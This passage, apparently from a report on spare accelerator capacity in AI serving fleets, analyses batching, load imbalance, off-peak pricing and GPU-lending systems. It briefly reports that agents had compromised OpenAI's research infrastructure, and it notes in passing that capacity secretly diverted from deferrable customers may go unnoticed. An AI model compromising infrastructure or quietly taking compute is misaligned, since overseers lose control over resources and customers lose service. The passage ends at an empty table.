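Zhu turns this trade into an exchange rate between interactive and deferrable tokens. The calculation takes its formula for the length of a decode step from the planning tool *inference-fleet-sim*, which adds a fixed time *W* to a time *H* for each request in the batch. With *W* at 12.8 milliseconds and *H* at 0.92 milliseconds, the formula matches all the times per token in LMSYS's table to within 6%.

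A provider that promises each interactive customer *s* tokens a second has to finish a step in 1 ÷ *s* seconds, so the batch can hold at most (1 ÷ *s* − *W*) ÷ *H* requests. Zhu's medium-sized model has a *W* of 10 milliseconds and an *H* of 0.12. A promise of 50 tokens a second limits the step to 20 milliseconds and the batch to 83 requests, for an output of about 4,170 tokens a second. A replica with only deferrable work can fill its memory with 256 requests. Each step then takes 41 milliseconds, and output rises to about 6,290. Therefore

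exchange rate = 6,290 ÷ 4,170 ≈ 1.5

Every interactive token takes time in which the replica could have produced 1.5 deferrable tokens. Mixing the two kinds of work in one batch doesn't avoid this loss, because a single interactive request forces the whole batch to stay small. The provider gets the most deferrable output by packing its interactive customers onto as few replicas as the latency target allows and leaving the rest for deferrable work.

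Suppose 20 such replicas serve 50,000 interactive tokens a second, 60% of what they could serve at the promised speed. If the customers are spread evenly across all 20, the provider can fill the gaps in the small batches with deferrable requests, and the replicas will produce about 33,000 more tokens a second. If the provider instead moves all the customers to 12 replicas, the other 8 can run deferrable requests in large batches and produce about 50,000.

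A borrowed accelerator can thus produce about 50% more than its interactive rating, but only if the borrower has the whole replica and can accept slow answers. An estimate based on the deferrable rating, however, can be too high. At that rating, the 20 replicas could produce about 126,000 tokens a second. Subtracting the 50,000 interactive tokens one for one would leave 76,000, about 50% more than the replicas can really produce on top of the interactive load.

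The rate depends heavily on the promised speed. In LMSYS's measurements, a GPU with 32 deferrable requests produces 1.3 times as many tokens as one limited to 16 interactive requests, 1.9 times as many as one limited to 8, and almost ten times as many as one limited to 1. Zhu's three models have rates of 1.24, 1.51 and 1.40, but their parameters are illustrative. Zhu's model also leaves out prefill time. A borrower with long prompts would gain less because the prompts' caches fill the memory at a smaller batch size.

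### Prefill and decode in each other's way

When the same accelerators both process prompts and generate answers, a long prompt can hold up every answer in progress. *Prorsa* (2026) measured this in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks during training. With DeepSeek-V3.2 spread over 16 groups of accelerators, one prompt could stall decoding in all the other groups, which left GPUs idle 36% to 60% of the time. Across all the models tested, the range was 4% to 60%. These figures show how bad the problem can get, but they don't measure how common it is in commercial serving, where requests arrive in a different pattern.

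Many providers therefore give each phase its own accelerators, a design called prefill-decode disaggregation. This stops prompts from delaying decode, but one pool can run short of capacity while the other has some to spare. *BanaServe* (2025) describes decode replicas that become a bottleneck on long answers while prefill replicas are underused. The best split also changes with the load. In a test with eight workers, *PEARL* (2026) found that an even split worked best at a batch size of 48, while five prefill workers and three decode workers did best at 64.

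Operators can't match every change in demand because they have to move whole replicas between the prefill and decode pools. According to *Crossflow* (2026), they make each pool large enough to absorb variation in its own demand. Suppose a service always needs eight replicas in total, but the number needed for prefill varies between three and five. With fixed pools, it needs five replicas in each, so two of the ten are idle at any moment.

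Memory also goes unused. A prefill replica can free a request's KV cache after handing it over, while the decode replica must hold the cache until the answer is complete. *RAPID-Serve* estimates that up to half of the total memory capacity can go unused when the two pools have equal numbers of GPUs.

### Waiting for the slowest accelerator

A very large model runs on many accelerators that exchange results at every layer, and none can continue until the slowest has finished. If the time each one needs is proportional to its load,

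useful share of time = average load ÷ highest load

If three accelerators have loads of 2,000, 4,500 and 3,000 tokens, the average load is 3,167 tokens, about 70% of the largest. The group therefore does useful work about 70% of the time, and the rest is lost while the other two accelerators wait for the busiest one.

*Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* (Chen, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that waiting for slower groups of chips took about 40% of execution time on Huawei's production service under its default routing policy. Each group handled its own requests, and groups with more cached text to read took longer. Counting requests doesn't reveal the imbalance, because two groups with the same number of requests can have very different amounts of cache to read. The router also can't easily correct an old decision, since moving a request means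 moving its cache.

Better routing recovers part of this time. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) tests a router that predicts which answers will end soon and sends new requests where they are least likely to create a new slowest group. On a cluster of 144 Huawei accelerators, it raised output by 15.4% on a production workload and 14.5% on Azure data, compared with the best standard method. Both tests ran near full load, and the Azure data included only answers of more than 1,000 tokens, which make imbalance worse. Huawei has since put the method into production.

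Mixture-of-experts models add another source of imbalance because they use some experts much more often than others. In *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving*, Li, Wang and So (2026) recorded which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B used during decode and calculated the load on each GPU. The useful share of time was 42% with 16 GPUs and 24% with 64. The share is lower in larger groups because each GPU holds fewer experts, so heavily and lightly used ones are less likely to average out.

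These percentages cover only the expert part of each layer, and they probably overstate the loss because they are calculated as if an expert with twice as many tokens takes twice as long. At small batch sizes, most of the time goes to reading the expert's weights, which takes as long for one token as for five.

The usual remedy is to place extra copies of popular experts on other GPUs and update the placement every few minutes. But the choice of experts changes at every decode step, so the placement is always somewhat out of date. *UltraEP* (2026) found that this remedy can even make the imbalance worse. In Li and colleagues' calculations for 64 GPUs, it lowered the useful share from 24% to 21%. Dividing the tokens optimally between the copies at every step would have raised the share to only 29%. Their own software comes within about 7% of the optimal division, but it can't remove the imbalance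 caused by where the copies are.

Results from a real service are more encouraging. LMSYS raised output per GPU by 13.5% on a group of 32 GPUs by using recorded requests to decide which experts to copy and where to place them. For prefill, it split every expert across all eight GPUs of a node, which requires more communication but gives each GPU the same amount of work.

Accelerators can also sit idle while they exchange data. At the speeds Li and colleagues cite for a widely used communication library, the exchanges for one layer take 313 microseconds with 16 GPUs and 487 with 64. In a model with 60 such layers, that adds up to 19 milliseconds per decode step with 16 GPUs and 29 with 64, during which the arithmetic units are idle unless the software gives them other work. vLLM can split a batch in two and process one half while the other half's data is in transit.

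These losses should not be added together, because Huawei's 40% and the loss from imbalance between experts can include the same seconds. A GPU that is late for one reason hides delays elsewhere in the group.

### Waiting for the host computer

The host computer assigns requests to batches, tracks the KV cache and launches the programs that run on the accelerator. If it falls behind, the accelerator sits idle. *Hummingbird* (2026) reports that these idle gaps typically take 5% to 8% of GPU time, though its tests include training as well as inference.

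The accelerator sits idle most with small models, because it finishes each program before the host can launch the next. *TaxBreak* (2026) tested OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, on an H100 with a batch of four. The host launched about 93,000 programs in the test, and GPU utilization was 15.5%. On a large model each program runs longer, so the same delay takes up a smaller share of the time. Newer versions of vLLM and SGLang also prepare the next step while the GPU is working on the current one, as *Blink* (2026) describes.

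The most detailed evidence from a commercial fleet comes from *Herschel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Alibaba's services. Its monitoring system, also called Herschel, attaches to a running service for about 30 seconds and records what the service's host and accelerators do. In one service that ran prefill for GLM-5.2 on four of Alibaba's own accelerators, the chips were idle for 13.8 seconds of a 25-second window while they waited for commands.

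The recordings showed that, before sending each command, the host created the storage objects that would later hold the KV cache, although the accelerators didn't need these objects to start calculating. Alibaba changed the software to create them while the accelerators were working.

The change raised prefill output by only 3.3% on short prompts, though eliminating all 13.8 seconds of idleness could have more than doubled it. The study doesn't explain the difference. Some of the idleness may have come from a lack of requests, since that also leaves accelerators waiting for commands, or the recorded window may have been unusually bad. Either way, the 55% idle time in that window is a poor estimate of what better software could recover.

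Herschel also found accelerators doing useless work. In some of Alibaba's Qwen services, the prefill accelerators kept drafting tokens for speculative decoding, but the decode accelerators never received them. Drafting took 8.8% of the time spent running the model and choosing tokens. Measuring idle time could not have revealed this waste, because the chips were calculating throughout. Removing most of the drafting made the first token arrive about 6% sooner on short prompts.

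Over six months, the Alibaba team collected about 17,000 recordings from more than 120 model variants and found at least one known inefficiency in 23% of the recordings. This figure doesn't measure wasted capacity, because a recording may contain an inefficiency that has little effect. The measured gains from fixes to large models were mostly below 10%. The largest improvement was for small models on one of Alibaba's accelerators, where a set of changes reduced the time per output token by 8% to 32%.

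### How much has software recovered?

Larger gains come from combining many changes. In December 2025, the vLLM team reported about 2,200 tokens a second per H200 GPU for a DeepSeek model, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. The team credits faster GPU programs and overlapping calculation with communication. LMSYS raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output on H20 GPUs from 320 to 703 tokens a second per GPU, with 32 requests on each GPU.

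LMSYS's biggest gains came from reducing memory traffic, which makes sense because memory speed limits decode. Combining two operations raised output by 44%, since the chip no longer had to write out an intermediate result and read it back. Reorganizing the step that rescores drafted tokens to avoid repeated reads added 22.8%. Overlapping communication with calculation added about 4% in an earlier test.

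Software can recover some of the capacity lost to bad routing, late commands and repeated reads, but it can't make a small batch use most of an H100's arithmetic capacity without adding work, such as speculative decoding. Most of the gap between a decode accelerator's actual and peak arithmetic throughput is therefore not usable spare capacity.

Efficiency gains can still free whole accelerators. If a service produces 5% more tokens per chip, it can handle the same requests with nearly 5% fewer chips. Whoever controls the freed chips can use them without slowing service for any customer. At Alibaba, AI agents write and test such improvements, typically on 8 to 32 accelerators that are idle or that the company can take back at any time. Human experts review the changes before they reach customers.

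## What already uses the spare capacity?

The agents that improve Alibaba's serving software run on accelerators that customers don't need at the moment. Providers also use spare machines for research and training at night, sell slower answers at a discount, run AI agents for their own staff, and rent out servers. Someone who secretly took over one of these machines might not disturb any interactive customers, but an experiment or batch job would finish late or not at all.

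### Research and training at night

The best-documented case is one day at DeepSeek, from noon on February 27 to noon on February 28, 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's account. During the daytime peak, DeepSeek ran its services on all of its nodes, which are servers with eight NVIDIA H800 chips each. At night, it moved some of them to research and training. Its two models, V3 and R1, occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average. DeepSeek therefore released an average of about 51 nodes, or 18% of the peak, which adds up to roughly 9,800 GPU-hours over the day.

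These counts of assigned nodes don't show how busy the nodes were, and neither do DeepSeek's published speeds. The company reported 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens for the day, with average speeds per node of about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill and 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. At those speeds, the day's work would take 95 prefill nodes and 131 decode nodes running around the clock, or 226 to 227 nodes in total, which is almost exactly the average number assigned. DeepSeek therefore seems to have averaged the speeds over all the time its nodes were assigned, including any time when they were lightly loaded.

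DeepSeek's hourly chart shows cost, which depends on the number of nodes, and theoretical income, which depends on the number of tokens. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Mishra, 2025) describes the cost as fairly stable and the income as having large peaks, which suggests that DeepSeek released fewer nodes at night than the fall in traffic would have allowed. But the day's theoretical income was 6.5 times the cost, so even a proportional fall in cost would look small on a shared scale.

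If DeepSeek's traffic had followed the marketplace's daily pattern, which averages 69% of its peak, the load would have needed about 192 nodes on average. DeepSeek would then have given research 51 of the 86 nodes it could spare and kept 35 for serving. It may have had to keep some of those 35 because it could release decode capacity only in steps of 18 nodes (144 GPUs), the size of one copy of its decode system. Prefill units were smaller, at four nodes each.

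DeepSeek also charged customers less at night, which gave them a reason to move work into the quiet hours. Customers and the company's researchers therefore both used the night capacity, and any node serving customers was unavailable for research.

DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) lists later publications on the company's hardware and inference engine, but no newer figures for node use. The 18% figure comes from a single day 21 months ago, when DeepSeek's serving fleet had about 2,200 GPUs.

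### Batch, flex and off-peak prices

A provider can also fill quiet hours with work from customers who don't mind waiting. Zhu describes batch services, which usually answer within a day at half the standard price, and flex services, which are also cheaper but may be slow or unavailable at busy times. Current batch services don't charge for requests that expire. On October 31, 2026, Zhu checked prices on a large model router, a service that passes requests to many providers. The median batch and flex prices were both half the standard price for the same model and provider, while priority service cost twice the standard price. These prices stay the same whether the fleet is busy or idle. When too much batch work arrives, providers hold it back with rate limits and queues.

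Zhu's model offers a reason why half price might make sense. Let *P* be the interactive price of a token. Nobody would pay more than *P* for a delayed answer, since they could get an immediate one for that. Suppose that the most each buyer would pay is spread evenly between zero and *P*. At a discounted price *p*, a share 1 − *p* ÷ *P* of the potential work then arrives. If each token costs the provider *c*, profit is proportional to

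(*p* − *c*) × (1 − *p* ÷ *P*)

and it is highest at

best price = (*P* + *c*) ÷ 2

On an idle accelerator, *c* is little more than the cost of electricity, because the provider has already paid for the chip. The best price is then just over half of *P*. On a full fleet, a deferrable token displaces other paid work, so *c* also includes the lost income.

In Zhu's example of a typical Monday, an extra accelerator-hour is worth $1.51 at the busiest time. A replica of the largest model occupies eight accelerators and can produce about 20 million deferrable tokens an hour, so a million tokens use about $0.60 worth of capacity. If the interactive price is $3 per million tokens, the best deferrable price is $1.80, or 60% as much.

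A fixed half price loses the provider little profit while the fleet has spare capacity. If the best price were 50% of *P* and the provider charged 40%, it would lose only 4% of its profit from deferrable work. But when the fleet is full, buyers would have taken all the available capacity at the higher price, so the provider loses the full price difference on every token. In the Monday example, the fleet was full for four evening hours. Charging half price all day cost the provider 1.8% of its profit from deferrable work, all of it in those hours.

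Charging half price does not prove that providers have spare capacity, since they may simply have picked a round number. The formula also depends on an even spread of buyers, which Zhu assumes for convenience. If nobody would pay more than 60% of *P* for a delayed answer, the best price on an idle accelerator would be 30% of *P*. Competition from resale markets such as Qubax could push the price down further, toward *c*.

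The model also shows that capacity can stay idle while people still have work for it. At half price, buyers submit only half of the work they would run for free. The provider could attract more work by charging less, but it would earn less overall. This may be why some accelerators in a profitable fleet sit idle.

Longer deadlines make a fixed price easier to defend, because the provider can do the work at the cheapest time before the deadline. For a day with unusually high deferrable demand, Zhu calculated the best price for the medium-sized model. It peaked at 78% of the interactive price with a 15-minute deadline, 68% with an hour, and 53% with four hours. So half the interactive price is close to the best price for a day-long batch service, even if the fleet fills up every evening, as long as it has enough room at night.

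Deferrable work also makes a larger reserve worth holding, as in the newsvendor example. Zhu calculates that if such work can recover half of a replica's cost, the provider should let interactive demand exceed capacity only 3.0% to 4.0% of the time, depending on the model, instead of 5.8% to 7.7%.

### A simulated week

Zhu tested these ideas on a simulated fleet of 512 accelerators that served three models for a week. Interactive customers needed 49% of the fleet on average. Deferrable work had a two-hour deadline, and Zhu set demand for it to fill another 35% of the fleet at half price. One provider charged half price all week and never changed the number of replicas of each model. Another used forecasts to revise its prices and replica counts every 15 minutes, and a third did the same with perfect knowledge of the future.

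| | Fixed half price | Forecasts | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode capacity used | 79.3% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Profit for the week | $344,100 | $369,800 | $371,800 |
| Interactive tokens below the promised speed | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Average wait for deferrable tokens | 11 minutes | 15 minutes | 21 minutes |

The simple discount raised utilization from 49% to 79%, and the more elaborate methods added only three or four points. None of them could have gone much further, because interactive work and the assumed deferrable demand add up to 84%. We can't tell from the simulation how full a real fleet is, because that depends on how much deferrable work customers have, which Zhu had to assume.

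Forecasts raised profit by 7.4% overall, but by only 2.5% on the five ordinary days. The largest gain, 38.4%, came on the day when a product launch doubled demand for the biggest model and the provider moved accelerators to it from another model. Raising the price of deferrable work would not have been enough that day, because interactive customers needed more replicas of the biggest model.

On another day, the grid operator made the site cut its power use for two hours. The provider with forecasts served all of its interactive customers and let deferrable output fall to 1.2 billion tokens, from 6.9 billion in the previous two hours. An insider who takes capacity from a fleet run this way takes it from the deferrable customers first, and they may not notice for a while because their jobs aren't due yet.

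### Microsoft's spot instances

Jaiswal and colleagues explain that Microsoft can also lease idle replicas of common models to outside customers as spot instances, which cost less because Microsoft may take them back. Taking one back usually takes about a minute and at most five, compared with about ten minutes to load a different model. At times, a quarter of the instances in a region are leased this way.

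Jaiswal and colleagues regard this as a lost opportunity, since renting to spot customers brings in less than Microsoft's own interactive and deferrable work. The quarter is also an upper limit on the share that spot customers were using, because Microsoft can put an instance on the spot market without finding anyone to rent it.

Microsoft's separate pools for interactive and deferrable work made the problem worse. Its deferrable requests arrive at a steady rate all week, so Jaiswal and colleagues designed SageServe to hold them in a queue and run them on the interactive machines during quiet hours. The system measures how much memory a model's replicas are using, not counting the weights. When usage is below 60%, it releases one request from the queue, and below 50% it releases two. A request that has waited ten hours gets the same priority as interactive work, which leaves plenty of time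 to meet a 24-hour deadline.

In a simulation of one day's traffic, merging the pools saved 52 instance-hours in a region with 80 instances, equivalent to about two instances running all day. Response times barely changed. The saving was small partly because two of the four models received so few requests that they stayed at the minimum number of instances with or without merging.

Forecasting brought further savings. On a busy day, the merged system used 302 instance-hours across three regions for one model, Llama 2, when it only reacted to changes in load. Hourly forecasts cut that to 227, or by 25%, but made responses slightly slower. Two more cautious versions, which waited for the load to change before following the forecast, saved 18% and 23% without slowing responses. The 25% comes from a simulation in which Microsoft had already merged the pool, so it excludes the gain from merging.

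In the simulation, the instances that SageServe saved went to the spot market, so more efficient serving gave outside renters more capacity. In a real region, those renters would lose their machines first if someone diverted the capacity to another use.

### The provider's own agents

AI companies are also becoming heavy users of their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. The research organization's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did.

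These researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about once a month, according to Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day, four times the August figure. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

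DeepSeek's figures give a rough estimate of the hardware this takes. At its R1 prices, DeepSeek's tokens would have brought in $562,000 that day from an average of 1,814 GPUs, or about $310 per GPU. At the same rate, $2,400 of AI use would occupy about eight GPUs for a day, and a thousand researchers each using that much would occupy about 8,000. OpenAI has different models, prices and chips, so the real number could be several times higher or lower. A few very heavy users could also raise the average well above the median.

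Dollar figures don't show whether these agents run on the accelerators that serve customers. Even if they do, the agents only partly fill the quiet hours. OpenAI's researchers use them throughout the working day, when many customers are busy too, so much of this work adds to peak demand. Agents that keep running after their users go home make more use of the spare capacity at night.

OpenAI's report also contains a natural experiment on how quickly researchers find new uses for computing. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that total use fell by about 2%.

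This was research computing rather than a serving fleet, and the GPUs were already assigned to people with other experiments to run. Still, it suggests that a large AI company has a backlog of work ready to run when accelerators become free. That backlog can't use the accelerators when shared tools stop working. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the software service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

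### Resale, shortage and surplus

Some companies have more accelerators than they can fill by any of these means. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, based on conversations with GPU brokers, that some AI startups had rented too many servers. Faisal (2026) summarizes the report in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. One of the startups renting out its excess capacity is well known and earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. A broker expects more companies to rent out their GPUs between training runs, when they would otherwise be idle.

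Rental prices have fallen in part of the market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and Faisal cites drops of 30% to 40% within a few weeks on some long leases. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that SpaceX has cut the rent on its chips and that Anthropic has returned some.

Other evidence suggests a shortage, or at least no general glut. Faisal also reports that Anthropic recently took over excess capacity from SpaceX's AI unit, and that some companies still can't get enough computing. Several published price indices have stayed fairly steady, though they mostly cover specialist GPU rental firms rather than the largest cloud companies. OpenAI says computing is one of the limits on its research, even though it has considerably more available than in 2025.

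These reports conflict less than they seem to. The price of a long lease reflects what people expect to need over several years, while a provider that turns flex customers away on a busy afternoon is short of capacity for an hour or two. Anthropic could return one group of chips and rent another that was cheaper or suited its models better. A startup with idle servers between training runs can't easily help a provider that needs more replicas in the next ten minutes.

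The resale reports contain little about serving fleets, because most of the surplus they describe comes from companies that rented GPUs for training. But rental prices affect how hard a provider tries to fill its quiet hours. Suppose a provider could rent out an idle accelerator for $2 an hour, and each deal cost $50 in staff time and lost loading time. The deal would pay off after 25 hours. If the rent fell by 35%, to $1.30, it would take more than 38 hours. Short gaps would then be less likely to be rented out, so more of the capacity that looks idle would actually be idle.

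## How much can be lent to other work before customers' requests slow down?

How useful a gap is also depends on how quickly the provider can take the accelerator back when customers return. Operators can lend a whole accelerator while its model has no requests, but the next customer then has to wait. Or they can load a second program beside the first and let it use whatever time and memory the first doesn't need, which makes switching much faster but leaves the borrower less room. The main studies of both methods put the lendable share at about a quarter to a half of GPU-time, but mostly for small or little-used models, and the share drops steeply under strict latency targets.

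### Handing over a whole accelerator

The most detailed evidence on the first method comes from ModelLess, Ant Group's system for lending out idle GPUs. Shi and colleagues first counted the company's little-used services on NVIDIA H20 cards, defined as those that averaged at most one request every 20 seconds on a chosen day and occupied at most ten cards. They found about 1,000 such services, which together occupied about 4,000 cards.

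In the ordinary week that Shi and colleagues analyzed, only 223 of the services, which together had 1,100 cards, received any customer requests. Some had become busier since the census. About half of the 223 averaged more than one request every 20 seconds, and the busiest received about 100 a second.

Shi and colleagues then simulated that week on the 1,100 cards, using the actual arrival times of requests. They varied the idle threshold, which is how long a service goes without requests before it sleeps and releases its cards. In the main simulation, they assumed that waking takes 5 seconds, which is realistic if the model's weights stay in the server's main memory. GLM-5.2, a 373-gigabyte model on eight H20s, took 2.9 to 4.4 seconds to wake, compared with more than four minutes for a cold start.

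With an idle threshold of 60 seconds for every service, the cards were asleep for 47.8% of the week. Excluding services that would have missed their latency targets reduced this to 38.8%. Subtracting the time the borrower needs to load and leave, and the gaps too short to be useful, left 37.9%, equivalent to 417 cards. Using the best threshold for each service raised the final figure to 46.1%, or 507 cards, because a service that misses its target at 60 seconds may meet it at ten minutes and can then still lend out its longest gaps.

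The supply of lendable cards was fairly steady. At least 276 cards were lendable in 95% of minutes with the fixed threshold, and at least 342 with separate thresholds. During the National Day holiday week, the lendable share rose to 54.5%.

These percentages exclude the roughly 3,000 cards without customer traffic. Ant Group keeps models loaded on those cards so that it can return to an earlier version or run tests, and automatic health checks would keep waking them. If the company could answer the checks without waking the models, it might be able to lend nearly all of those cards too. The lendable share of the original 4,000 cards is therefore between about 10% and 88%, depending mostly on whether it can do this.

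### Short windows and long ones

At the 60-second threshold, the median window in which a borrower could use a card lasted 62 seconds, but 59% of the sleeping time fell in windows longer than an hour. The median counts each window once, regardless of length. If a card has 59 one-minute windows and one 90-minute window, the median is one minute, but the long window provides 60% of the time.

The average card slept for about 11.5 hours a day and its owner woke it 99 times, so the mean sleep window was about 7 minutes, far above the median. Requests that come in clusters would produce this pattern, with a minute or two between some requests and hours between clusters.

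A longer threshold skips the short windows. With a 30-second threshold, cards slept for 52.6% of the week, and their owners woke them 194 times a day. With a 30-minute threshold, they slept for 26.7% of the week, and their owners woke them only about three times a day. An operator can therefore avoid nearly all of these disturbances to customers and keep about half of the sleeping time.

The borrower's loading time makes little difference because most of the lendable time is in long windows. When Shi and colleagues raised the loading time from 2 to 30 seconds, lendable capacity fell only from 512 cards to 474. The time the owner needs to resume matters far more, because customers have to wait through it.

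### How the latency test changes the answer

Shi and colleagues tried several definitions of acceptable service. In the table below, a request "waits" if it arrives while the model is asleep or waking up. The percentages are shares of GPU-time, using the best threshold for each service, before subtracting the time the borrower takes to load and leave.

| Test that each service must pass | 5 s to recover | 60 s | 240 s |
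|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of requests wait | 47.7% | 42.5% | 34.4% |
| At most 10% of requests wait | 34.0% | 24.8% | 19.4% |
| At most 1% of requests wait | 14.9% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Mean time to first token rises by less than 2 s | 46.5% | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Fewer than half wait, and at most 0.5% time out after 90 s | 47.7% | 42.5% | 7.8% |

The last row shows the test used for the 38% and 46% figures. With a 5-second recovery, nobody times out, so only the median matters. With a 240-second recovery, the customer whose request wakes the model always times out. A service with 1,000 requests a week is allowed only five timeouts, so it can wake up at most five times. The lendable share falls from 47.7% to 7.8%. Under the median rule alone it would fall only to 34.4%, so the timeout limit accounts for most of the drop. If 5% of requests may time out, the lendable share at 240 seconds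 is 16.4%.

The test based on the mean is sensitive to recovery time for a similar reason. If each delayed customer waits 5 seconds, up to 40% of customers can be delayed before the mean rises by 2 seconds. If each waits 60 seconds, only about 3% can be.

The 1% test leaves little to lend at any recovery time, but it is stricter than a normal latency target because it counts every wait, however short. Shi and colleagues found that models of around 32 billion parameters woke in 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. If the borrower also left within a second, many of the delayed customers would still get their first token within 2 seconds, but they would fail the 1% test. For such models, the lendable share under a 2-second target at the 99th percentile could be well above 15%.

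Most of the harm doesn't show up in averages over all requests, because the busiest services receive most of the requests and hardly ever sleep. With a two-minute threshold and a 5-second recovery, only 0.1% of all requests had to wait, and the mean time to first token rose by 4 milliseconds. But at 10% to 20% of services, more than half of the requests had to wait with thresholds between 30 seconds and two minutes.

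Shi and colleagues call their capacity figures upper bounds, for several reasons. The simulation treats all the replicas of a service as idle together and ignores whether the free cards are on the same server, which matters to a borrower that needs eight of them. It also assumes a borrower always has work ready. They chose the best threshold for each service after seeing the whole week, which an operator can't do. The simulation starts counting idle time when the last request arrives rather than when its answer is finished, so it overstates idleness for services with long answers. Finally, the 5 seconds cover only the time the owner's model needs to wake, not the time the borrower needs to release the cards.

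### Four hours on a real server

Shi and colleagues also ran the system for four hours on a server with eight H20s to see what customers would experience. The owner, a stand-in for one of Ant Group's search services, used four of the cards and received 336 requests. Whenever the owner had been idle for 30 seconds, GLM-5.2 took over all eight cards to work through a queue of long documents.

The owner's model alone would have kept the server computing 1.0% of the time. With the borrower, the server computed 51.5% of the time, and no request failed. The median time to first token was 176 milliseconds, so most customers would not have noticed anything. However, about 12% of requests waited more than 2 seconds, and the 99th percentile was 10.1 seconds. The borrower had to leave 41 times over 336 requests, which is also 12%, so nearly all of the slow requests were probably the ones that forced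 it out.

The 10-second tail is twice the recovery time assumed in the main simulation. Customers in that tail waited for the borrower to leave, the owner's model to wake, and then prefill to finish. The service would still pass a test based on the median and timeouts, but would fail one based on the 90th or 99th percentile.

Frequent interruptions also make the borrower lose some of its work. In the run described above, ModelLess saved unfinished answers to main memory and continued them later. In a second run, they were discarded and restarted. Saving them gave the borrower at least 22% more output for the same time on the cards. The advantage is largest with long texts, since pausing and resuming a text of 128,000 tokens took 6 seconds, while processing it again would have taken about a minute.

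In the second run, the model software crashed three times during handovers, and four of the owner's requests failed while it restarted. The sleeping models and saved answers needed for handovers also took up about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes of main memory, so only a few large models can take turns on one server.

### Running a second program on the same accelerator

If both programs stay loaded, a provider can switch between them in milliseconds instead of seconds. But the ordinary ways of sharing a GPU still delay many requests, as Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Berth* by running an image-recognition model alongside a training job. Alone on the GPU, the image model answered 97.3% of requests within its 15-millisecond target. When the two programs took turns, which is NVIDIA's default, it answered 64.9% on time. When they ran simultaneously, it answered none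 on time because training work was already running or queued ahead of the requests.

The Berth system holds back the training job's commands while a customer's request is in progress. At other times it lets only about a millisecond of training work queue up, so a new request never has much ahead of it. In 31 tests, the customers' programs met their targets for 95.8% of requests on average, compared with 97.9% when running alone. Training went about as fast as it did when the programs took turns. An older system protected the image model about as well but slowed training to 6% of its normal speed, so a method that protects customers can easily slow the other work too much for lending to be worthwhile.

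*Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent has run in production for more than three months on about 8,050 GPUs. The system uses the time between customers' requests to run inference that can be delayed. When a request arrives, it closes the channel through which the delayable work reaches the GPU. This takes less than a millisecond, and the hardware saves the interrupted work.

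Valve restarts the borrower only after the GPU has been idle for twice the longest pause it has observed between the tokens of an answer, so the borrower interrupts each request at most once. If customers need more memory, Valve takes it from the borrower's KV cache, and the borrower later recomputes whatever it lost. Valve also keeps some memory free for customers and enlarges this reserve quickly when they start to fill it.

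Over one week, borrowers ran for 34.6% of the time on average and did as much work as 2,170 dedicated GPUs, or 27% of the fleet. They therefore did about 78% as much work per hour of running as they would have on dedicated GPUs. Some of the loss probably comes from having less memory and from recomputing lost results.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on latency by replaying ten pairs of production workloads in a test cluster. In all ten, the time to first token rose by less than 5% and the time per later token by less than 2%. The production result is strong evidence that the idle time is usable, but the evidence that customers hardly notice is weaker, since ten pairs can't cover everything that happens on 8,050 GPUs. Some of these customers are Tencent's own training systems, which need quick answers from models that grade other models' work.

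### Reinforcement learning on serving GPUs

ROSE uses a similar approach for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that the model's practice attempts, called rollouts, took more than 70% of the training time. Demand for rollouts varies so much that, with one common training method, some steps needed up to 5.7 times the planned number. Rollouts are also easy to interrupt, because a delayed attempt can continue on another GPU while the others carry on.

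Gao and colleagues estimated spare capacity by taking a day of requests from a production fleet and replaying them on eight H800 GPUs running an eight-billion-parameter model. On average, the requests used 18.9% of the compute units and 14.3% of the memory. These figures are not measurements of the fleet itself, and they depend on the number of GPUs in the test. Four GPUs would have shown roughly twice the utilization for the same requests.

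ROSE keeps both models in memory but lets only one compute at a time. Before it runs any rollout work, it calculates how long the most urgent customer can still wait:

slack = latency limit − time already waited − predicted time to do the customer's work

Suppose a request's first token is due within 500 milliseconds, and the request has already waited 100 and needs 150 for prefill. That leaves 250 milliseconds of slack, so ROSE can first run a 60-millisecond piece of rollout work. It makes the same calculation for the next token of every answer in progress. To keep each delay short, it splits the rollouts' prompts into pieces of about 512 tokens.

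ROSE applies a similar rule to memory, reserving part of it for customers, for example 20%. When customers' requests start to use that reserve, ROSE immediately halves the rollouts' share and moves the affected attempts to other GPUs. The rollouts don't get the memory back until the next training step, which keeps it from repeatedly moving back and forth between the two models.

Gao and colleagues compared ROSE with simpler methods on a pair of small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and a pair of larger ones (32 billion each). The table shows 99th-percentile times in milliseconds.

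| | Small: first token | Small: later tokens | Large: first token | Large: later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
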